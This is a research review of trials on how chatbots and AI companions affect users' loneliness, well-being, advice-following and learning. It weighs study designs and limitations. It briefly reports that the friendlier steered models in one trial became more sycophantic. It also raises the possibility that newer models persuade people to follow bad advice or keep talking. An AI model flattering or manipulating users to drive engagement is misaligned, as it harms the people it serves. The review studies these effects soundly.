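*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found a less encouraging pattern. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second, and also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. People who used the chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person.

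Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company. That may be right, but the second survey measured current use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone whose relationship ended in the eleventh month might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Earlier use is more informative because it came before the outcome, and it had no clear association with later well-being except through later use.

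The estimated links were also small. The part of the association that ran from early use through later use was 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations of well-being. 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't remove differences they didn't measure. The study is therefore good evidence that intensive use can last for a year, but weak evidence of how it affects people.

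### When assigned and chosen use disagree

The clearest example of the problem is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to type to a chatbot, speak to one with a neutral voice or speak to one with a more engaging voice. Each person was also randomly assigned to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations about anything. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

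The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes, but participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to spend on it, so random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the assigned conditions.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but not enough. Two people may be equally lonely on the first day, but one may then have a miserable second week and start talking to the chatbot every night. Her heavy use would predict a bad score at the end even if the chatbot had no effect on her. The average participant also spent only about five minutes a day on the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the trial's results apply to people who spend hours on it.

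Some of the trial's more favourable findings have a related weakness. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after controlling for how long they used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it after learning which version they had. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, ten minutes a day may be normal for someone with the voice version and unusually long for someone who has to type. The analysis would then compare an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen or lonely text user. Controlling for usage time, which the assigned version may have changed, can therefore bring selection bias back into a randomised trial.

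As a group, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the four weeks than at the start. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. The improvement among Ash users has the same limitation.

To learn how the amount of use affects people, researchers have to vary it at random. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those asked to have the conversations rated them as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner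 alone more often.

This is much better evidence of harm than the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because the participants' moods could not determine which group they were in. But the result may not apply to people who choose to confide in an AI after a bad day, because participants who had to find something personal to discuss every day may have dwelt on problems they would otherwise have ignored. A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found no overall effect on social health. With 183 participants, it could easily have missed an effect of a tenth or even a quarter of a standard deviation.

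Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took assistants away instead. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

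This trial comes closer than the others to providing the missing benchmark because it estimates how existing users would fare without an assistant. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for those who normally spent more time on AI each day. A calculation weighted by minutes of use would not have shown this difference.

These results call for caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in and the effect on loneliness was small. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to receive a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who value an assistant most were probably missing, as were the programmers in METR's research who refused to work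 without AI.

Even so, the French and American trials suggest that selection doesn't explain all of the association between AI use and loneliness. Adding personal conversations made people lonelier, and removing assistants made people less lonely.

### Outages, bans and staggered launches

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control changes people's use of an assistant for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Such a *natural experiment* can replace random assignment if it affects the outcome only by changing use.

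ChatGPT outages are a good example, because they don't depend on how a student is doing. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used them to study 113 students on two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they generated 50 ChatGPT answers to each homework question and measured how closely each student's code resembled the nearest one. They matched OpenAI's outage record to the times each student worked on each question. If outages made students' code less like ChatGPT's, the researchers could check whether those students did better on later questions.

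Based on outages, a student's later grades fell by an estimated 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each earlier question on which the student submitted code identical to ChatGPT's. An ordinary comparison that ignored outages but adjusted for fixed differences between students put the fall at 0.02. It also suggested that using ChatGPT raised the grade on the current question by 0.18, but this benefit disappeared in the outage-based estimate.

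The direction of the long-run effect is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that a student whose code was 0.1 closer to ChatGPT's on each of 30 questions would score 18 percentage points lower on the next one, a huge drop when the average grade was 95%. Outages explained only a little of students' past use. A standard measure of their explanatory power was 5.6, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Students who worked for longer were more likely to experience an outage, so Lehmann and colleagues had to adjust for the time each student took. The later grades were for more homework, which students could also do with ChatGPT, so they don't measure what students could do alone.

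A ban affects many more people at once. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in spring 2023, which gave researchers a sudden change to study that programmers had not chosen. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with users elsewhere. In the first two business days of the ban, Italians became less likely to publish a new release of their software. Their total activity on the site did not change systematically.

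People soon found ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and greater use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The comparison therefore measures the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach and probably understates the effect of losing it. A two-day fall in software releases is also weak evidence about a programmer's skill or income a year later.

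Developers create similar opportunities when they launch a feature in some countries before others. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before it gave full access to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares how petitions changed in each place over those weeks. The tool changed how people wrote, but their petitions were no more successful.

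This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that petitions in all four countries would have followed similar trends without the tool. Trends were similar before the launch, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. The researchers also measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not a person used it. This avoids comparing keen users with everyone else, because a country's launch date doesn't depend on an individual petitioner's motivation.

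Outages, bans and staggered launches can remove selection bias, but the differences in use they create rarely last long enough to affect people's incomes or careers. Outages last for hours, people evade bans, and a staggered launch ends when the last country gets the feature.

### Judging the adviser

The return gap is also a limited model for evaluating assistants because it measures how investors used a fund, not how good the fund was. A fund that loses 5% every year has a return gap of zero. Similarly, if an assistant lowered every weekly score in the two-week example by 5 points, the gaps would still be +1.25 and −2.5. A developer who wants to know whether its assistant helps people needs to measure the assistant's effect on them, as a financial adviser would need to measure what the advice did for clients.

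Finance researchers trying to measure this faced the same selection problem. *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. For some years, new members could choose to invest through a broker who would recommend funds. Members who chose a broker tended to have less financial experience, so comparing their results with other members' would have been unfair to the brokers.

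The plan later stopped offering brokers to new members, which let Chalmers and Reuter work out what brokers' clients would otherwise have done. They identified the kinds of people who had been most likely to choose a broker. Once brokers were unavailable, new members of this kind turned disproportionately to target-date funds, which hold a ready-made mix of investments and reduce the risk as retirement approaches. These funds were therefore a realistic benchmark. Compared with matched portfolios of target-date funds, the brokers' clients earned less for taking similar risks, partly because the brokers' fees averaged 0.90% a year.

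Whether the brokers helped their clients depends on what the clients would have done without them. If they would have left their savings in cash, the brokers might have made them richer. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that an assistant's effect on people's lives should be measured against what they would otherwise have been doing. An assistant's logs don't record that, but researchers can find out by randomly varying who has access and asking those without it what they did instead.

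## What have trials of AI advice and companionship found weeks later?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published some of the largest trials of how conversations with AI affect people weeks later. One tested a single session of personal advice. Two others, run with the University of Oxford, tested up to a month of conversations with a model whose friendliness was varied. People acted on the advice and grew attached to the friendlier versions of the model, but neither the advice nor the friendliness made a lasting difference to their well-being. Some trials of chatbots built for mental health have found clear benefits, mostly by comparing users with people who had no chatbot.

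### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk for 20 minutes with one of nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen subject. They differed in whether the model had instructions to stress safety, whether it had instructions to suggest concrete steps, and whether it had access to the participant's answers and personal details. The control group talked with the ninth version about their hobbies.

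About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. GPT-4o made suggestions in the hobby conversations too, about four for every ten exchanges. Giving the model access to personal details raised the share in the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to stress safety or give concrete steps made no detectable difference.

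Nobody checked whether people had done what they said. Some may have said yes out of politeness, and trying a new board game counted the same as confronting a partner. The 16-point difference between the groups is more informative than the 75.6%, because politeness should inflate both groups' figures. People also said they had followed more than 60% of the advice that a language model rated as high-stakes, so they don't seem to have trusted the advice only on trivial matters.

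Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, into one score whose units are roughly standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups' scores had changed by 0.09 less than the hobby group's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 less). By the follow-up, they had changed by 0.02 less (0.07 less to 0.04 more). Any lasting advantage of advice over a chat about hobbies was therefore probably smaller than 0.04 standard deviations, or about one point out of 100 on the WHO-5. People whose model had access to their personal details did slightly better at follow-up (by 0.05) than people whose model didn't, but no better than the hobby group.

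Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, by 0.11 at follow-up. This difference isn't proof that the advice worked, because in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

About 6% to 8% of participants got markedly worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, with similar rates in every group. These similar rates are reassuring only about GPT-4o as the trial used it, with a second model screening every reply and blocking any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

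### What the hobby group can and cannot show

Both groups spent 20 minutes with the same model and knew they were in a study, so the novelty of the conversation and the pleasure of getting attention should affect both about equally. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from discussing a personal problem and getting advice on it instead of discussing a hobby.

The trial compared AI advice with casual AI chat, so it did not measure the effect of talking to an AI at all. The difference between the groups would be zero whether both kinds of conversation had raised well-being by three points or lowered it by three points. The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", but the trial shows only that advice was no better than casual chat. Scores in both groups were roughly back to their starting level by the follow-up, but we don't know what they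 would have been without any conversation.

The immediate difference in well-being is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the paper's summary, personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but according to its discussion, talking about hobbies temporarily raised it. Because both groups talked to an AI, comparing them can't show how much the advice lowered well-being and how much the hobby conversations raised it.

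The trial can help a developer decide whether an assistant should give personal advice or stick to lighter subjects, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to ask an assistant, a friend or nobody about a problem at work.

### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when a model tries to befriend its user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, another 1,506 had one conversation and, about five weeks later, answered more questions. Both trials randomly assigned how friendly the model was and whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics.

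Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's friendliness by *steering*, which means changing the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text as it produces a reply. They collected thousands of paired replies, one meant to build a relationship with the user and one meant to keep its distance, and used them to find a list of numbers that separates the two styles. Adding this list to the model's own numbers made it joke, describe feelings and show interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They produced five levels of friendliness by adding or subtracting the list at full or half strength, or leaving the model unchanged.

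The researchers steered the model to be friendly or cold instead of just telling it to, because a participant could undo an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated attempts, such requests hardly affected the steered model. The friendlier settings also made the model more sycophantic, so the trials measured the effect of a whole manner of talking, including flattery, and not of warmth alone.

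The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. Scores are out of 100 except in the last two rows, which are in standard deviations.

| Participant's answer or score | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, whole month | +0.2 |
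| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 |

(The differences in helpfulness, emotional health and social health were not clearly different from zero.)

The friendly model's lead in engagingness shrank by 62% as people tired of it and came to find the cold one more engaging. The friendly model was still ahead after a month, but a developer who compared the two after a single session would have overestimated its lasting lead nearly threefold. Using later ratings instead of immediate ones, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode, would have shown a smaller lead without revealing that the friendly model left people no better off. Helpfulness ratings were more informative here, since the friendly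 model didn't lead on them at any point in the month.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderate friendliness setting, and people reacted less well to the friendliest one. Kirk and colleagues also rated the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about halfway between the unsteered model and the moderate setting.

They argue that people can come to want an AI more while liking it less, as happens with some addictions. Over the month, participants became sadder about each week's conversations ending and felt less understood. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the question meant something different because the conversations were ending for good.

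The researchers also found that 23% of individual participants came to want the model more while liking it less. This is weak evidence of dependency. About 68% came to want the model more and 41% came to like it less, so we'd expect about 28% to show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between friendly and cold models is more convincing because participants were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people who had a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern.

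Friendly models lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold model did right after a conversation, but this benefit faded with repeated conversations. The monthly measures covered well-being, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. Their intervals rule out a gain over the cold model of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health or 0.10 in social health.

### Comparing a month with a single session

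Discussing personal matters for a month left participants with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than discussing politics did (interval −0.11 to −0.01). This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good.

To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people from the other trial, who had talked to the model only once. Those who had discussed politics for a month were in better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed personal matters were in about the same emotional health as that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were more of a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

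This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers randomly assigned people to a model and subject within each trial, but not to the trial itself. Someone who signs up for 21 sessions may have more free time or a steadier routine than someone who signs up for one, and either could affect how their mood changes over a month. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool and adjusted for starting scores, but they describe the comparison as non-causal.

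At the end of the study, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the model. After a month 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. This result has the same problem, because participants may have grown attached to the model, but people who keep a month of appointments may also be more inclined to say goodbye. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly assign one set of volunteers to a month or a single session.

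### Conversations that people choose

In all these trials, the researchers told participants to talk to an AI, but people who choose to talk to one may benefit more. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred an AI. Trials that assign conversations may therefore underestimate AI's appeal to those who seek it out. But participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings measure satisfaction rather than later outcomes.

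Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in data from the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial, where daily conversations moved people's preferences away from humans and towards AI when the conversations were personal. Kirk and colleagues' participants became more interested in AI companionship after a month with a friendly model, but their well-being did not improve. The fact that people want to use an assistant more is therefore poor evidence that it is helping them.

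### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

The French trial of daily personal conversations and the American trial that took assistants away both measured the effect of AI use and linked more use to more loneliness. A Canadian trial compared chatbot use with human contact. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, talking to a chatbot designed as a caring friend, or writing one sentence in a journal.

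Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 2% among students who talked to the chatbot and those who wrote in the journal, and by about 9% among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, so a developer who looked only at mood after each conversation would have concluded that the chatbot worked.

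The comparison with a human was not entirely even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Neither point explains why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal. First-year students also have plenty of chances to meet people, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound. The evidence on older people is too limited to show whether they benefit. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total, and its estimate for loneliness is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm.

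Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. They asked participants in the two chatbot groups to have three sessions a week for three weeks. On a standard nine-question depression test, both groups improved more than the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The study found no significant differences in anxiety, on the WHO-5 well-being index or on a second depression test, and no significant difference when it compared the two chatbots directly.

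ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised product, so this trial is some of the most direct evidence that a general assistant can help with low mood, but the evidence is still weak. Only 147 people took part, and fewer than half of those assigned to the therapy chatbot completed all their sessions. The ChatGPT result on the first depression test would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. The trial was also too small to distinguish a useful gain in well-being from no gain.

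### Chatbots built for mental health

Trials of products that follow a method of therapy have found larger benefits. An early one tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Those who used it improved more on all three kinds of symptom (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

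A trial in Israel was much larger and lasted longer. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. Kai combines exercises from several kinds of therapy with open conversation. The programmes lasted 12 weeks, and the researchers followed up with participants three months later.

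| Measure | Group | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being (WHO-5, higher is better) | Kai | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| | Group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| | Waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21, lower is better) | Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| | Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| | Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

At 12 weeks, Kai's users scored about 9 points higher on the WHO-5 well-being index than people on the waiting list, and the difference had not shrunk three months later. They also had less anxiety and depression, but the groups did not differ in symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The effects are large, and the follow-up is among the longest in any trial of a conversational AI.

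More than half of the difference in anxiety arose because people on the waiting list got worse. The benefit could still be real, because if the term was stressful for everyone, a chatbot that kept students from becoming more anxious helped them. A waiting list can also exaggerate a treatment's effect if people are disappointed not to get it. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because students in group therapy became just as anxious. But Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive given that the groups had about 20 members each and had no detectable effect on anxiety.

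There are other reasons to be cautious about the trial. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to ConsultantLive (2026). Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so their expectations may have affected the results. About 36% did not complete the three-month follow-up.

The paper also describes the trial as pre-registered, which would mean the researchers publicly fixed their plans before starting. But it dates the start of data collection to 10 April 2025, and the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from 12 May. The entry lists substance use as one of six primary outcomes. An earlier paper on the same trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, lists only the other five.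 That paper counts 995 participants instead of 977 and reports nearly identical results. Because both papers report the same trial, they do not independently confirm each other.

Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, and lonelier students sent more. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students benefited because they used Kai more. The trial randomised access to Kai but not the number of messages, so it can't show that sending more messages caused the improvement. The studies that linked heavy use to loneliness have the same weakness.

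Pooled results support a benefit for depression but are less clear on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* finds that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials (interval 0.17 to 0.62). Across eight trials, it finds almost no effect on anxiety, the symptom on which Kai did best. The benefit for depression doesn't seem to be due to comparing chatbots with waiting lists. In another review, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, the effect on depression was no smaller in trials that gave the control group something active to do. Both reviews cover narrow programmes for people with symptoms, and the second includes chatbots that follow fixed scripts, so neither shows how chatting to a general assistant affects someone with no particular problem.

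Patients in ordinary care may also benefit less than volunteers. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people waiting for therapy in London. After 12 weeks, depression scores had changed by about 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it. The researchers invited 625 patients, but only 76 entered and 30 of those dropped out, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

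### Gains that a broad scale can miss

Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting effect from a 20-minute conversation, but Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) found one from a conversation of the same length. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, they tested a chatbot that asks people what they have concluded from a breakup, such as that nobody will love them again, and helps them question it. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to one session or to questionnaires only, and measured the outcome with a 16-question scale about the breakup itself.

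A week later, distress had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group. After about 36 days, the difference had shrunk to 2.9 points, mainly because the control group caught up. The chatbot may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. Faster relief would still help a person who is miserable now, but a follow-up six months later might find no difference between the groups.

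The two trials differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the more specific scale. Everyone in the breakup trial had the problem that the chatbot addressed, and the control group had no conversation. About a third of participants also didn't answer the one-week questionnaire. People who had just spent 20 minutes working on their breakup may have felt they ought to report progress, which is easier to do on a scale that covers only the breakup.

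Still, a broad scale could miss a benefit that only some participants get. Suppose GPT-4o's advice helps one participant in ten sleep better, and each of them moves up two steps on the WHO-5 statement about waking up fresh and rested. Each gains 8 points out of 100, a change they would probably notice. The group's average rises by 0.8 points, or about 0.035 standard deviations if scores are as spread out as in the German survey. That effect would fall within the interval that Luettgau and colleagues reported, and mixing the WHO-5 with nine other questionnaires could dilute it further.

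The researchers could have reduced this problem by asking everyone, including the hobby group, to name a personal problem at the start and say at follow-up whether it had improved. All participants answered questions about health, careers or relationships before they were randomly assigned to a group, but only those in the advice groups rated how serious their problem was.

### Short follow-ups and older models

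Two or three weeks is long enough to find out whether someone has spoken to their manager, but not whether they have a better job. Harm from advice could also appear late, for example if someone leaves a partner, feels relieved for a month and then regrets it. Trials of mental health chatbots have the same limit. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of research with students, covers programmes that lasted from 7 days to 16 weeks. Even the Kai trial lasted only about six months.

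These results may not hold for newer models. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which was far smaller than the leading models even at the time. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial published in 2026, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as it was in October 2023. The results may be too pessimistic if newer models give better advice, but too optimistic if newer models are also better at persuading people to follow bad advice or to keep talking.

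Findings about how people react to any friendly, attentive machine may hold for longer than findings about the quality of one model's advice. Researchers can test this by repeating a trial with a different model. Shi and colleagues ran the same experiment with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 4.6, which was easy to do because their sessions lasted five minutes. Repeating a trial that follows people for six months is much harder, and no developer has published such a trial for each new version of its assistant.

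## What do trials that record learning, income or health find?

Few trials still measure exam marks, business results or patients' health, and most of those that do are short. In one school trial, a chatbot raised students' marks during practice but lowered them in the exam that followed. A trial with undergraduates found a gain that was still there a week later. An AI adviser for small businesses made no clear difference on average, but it seems to have helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones. An AI system for clinicians improved their notes without clearly improving their patients' health.

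### Marks with the chatbot and without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested a situation much like that of the student who does her mathematics homework with an assistant and then sits an exam alone. Their trial covered nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without books or devices. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

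- with their textbook and notes alone
- with GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4
- with GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

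(Marks are out of 100. The chatbot rows add each chatbot's estimated effect to the textbook group's average.)

Compared with having only a textbook, GPT Base raised students' practice marks by 48% but lowered their exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks, but its students did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. A developer who saw only the practice marks would have ranked both chatbots far above the textbook. Students had the chatbots only during practice, so the exam marks are the better measure of what they could do alone.

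Asking the students would not have corrected this mistake. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam marks. The first was that GPT Base's mistakes might have misled students, since it gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time. If so, exam marks should have fallen most on the problems it tended to get wrong. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice marks on those problems but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors, which were much rarer, may have lowered exam marks slightly. The researchers think it more likely that students used the chatbot as a crutch, since the message they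 sent most often was "What is the answer?" If so, a model that never made mistakes would raise practice marks further but could still leave students unprepared for the exam.

The chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. The trial's main limit is that students sat each exam straight after practising, so the exams measured what they had learned from one session rather than what they knew at the end of the year.

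### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, waited longer and found a benefit from AI access. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half the classroom sessions, chosen at random, allowed any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account, while the other half banned AI. All students took a short test without AI immediately afterwards, then took another test and wrote a second essay a week later.

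Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, their lead had shrunk by nearly half, to 3.9 points, although the two tests had different questions and their scores aren't strictly comparable. In standard deviations, the lead shrank less, from 0.28 to 0.21.

In the first session, graders scored the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but some of that text came from ChatGPT, so a second session was necessary. The essays from that session, a week later, contained no sign of AI text, and the AI group's essays still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher.

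Here the students' opinions were a good guide to AI's effect. Of those who used it, 88% said it was helpful. Students with access to it also estimated how much it had changed their test scores, and their average estimate was close to the measured effect.

The difference from the Turkish trial may come from how students used the chatbot. The undergraduates mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. This fits the crutch explanation, but the evidence is weak. The group was only 9% of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten people. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

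The subject may matter too. Someone can learn facts about carbon capture by reading a good explanation, but getting better at solving equations takes practice.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports another trial with a test one week later, this time of a mathematics tutor that gave structured help. Students with the tutor recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, so the tutor would have looked like a failure if judged by the number of questions completed. The only sign of a lasting benefit came when the tutor was part of a programme that required three correct answers in a row, and it was only marginally significant.

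Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. All of them first attempted problems with AI help and then had a lesson. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three ways of studying, and what they retained depended on how this practice was structured. Since everyone began with AI help, the study can't show whether students who never had it would have remembered less.

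### Learning over years

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest randomised trial of an AI tutor, which lasted two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students without giving them answers. Assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate for students who participated actively all year was 0.14 standard deviations.

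These are real gains in a school subject over a useful length of time, but Oreopoulos and Low note that they resemble the gains from Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may therefore have added little. They think the main obstacle was that students didn't engage with it enough. A tutor can't help students who ignore it, so engagement is worth measuring, even though it is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes.

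Such long trials are rare partly because AI changes quickly. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. It measured only immediate gains, partly because, according to the paper, the AI tutors could be out of date before a longer study was ready. It also had no group of students who practised without a tutor, so the gains could have come mostly from the practice problems.

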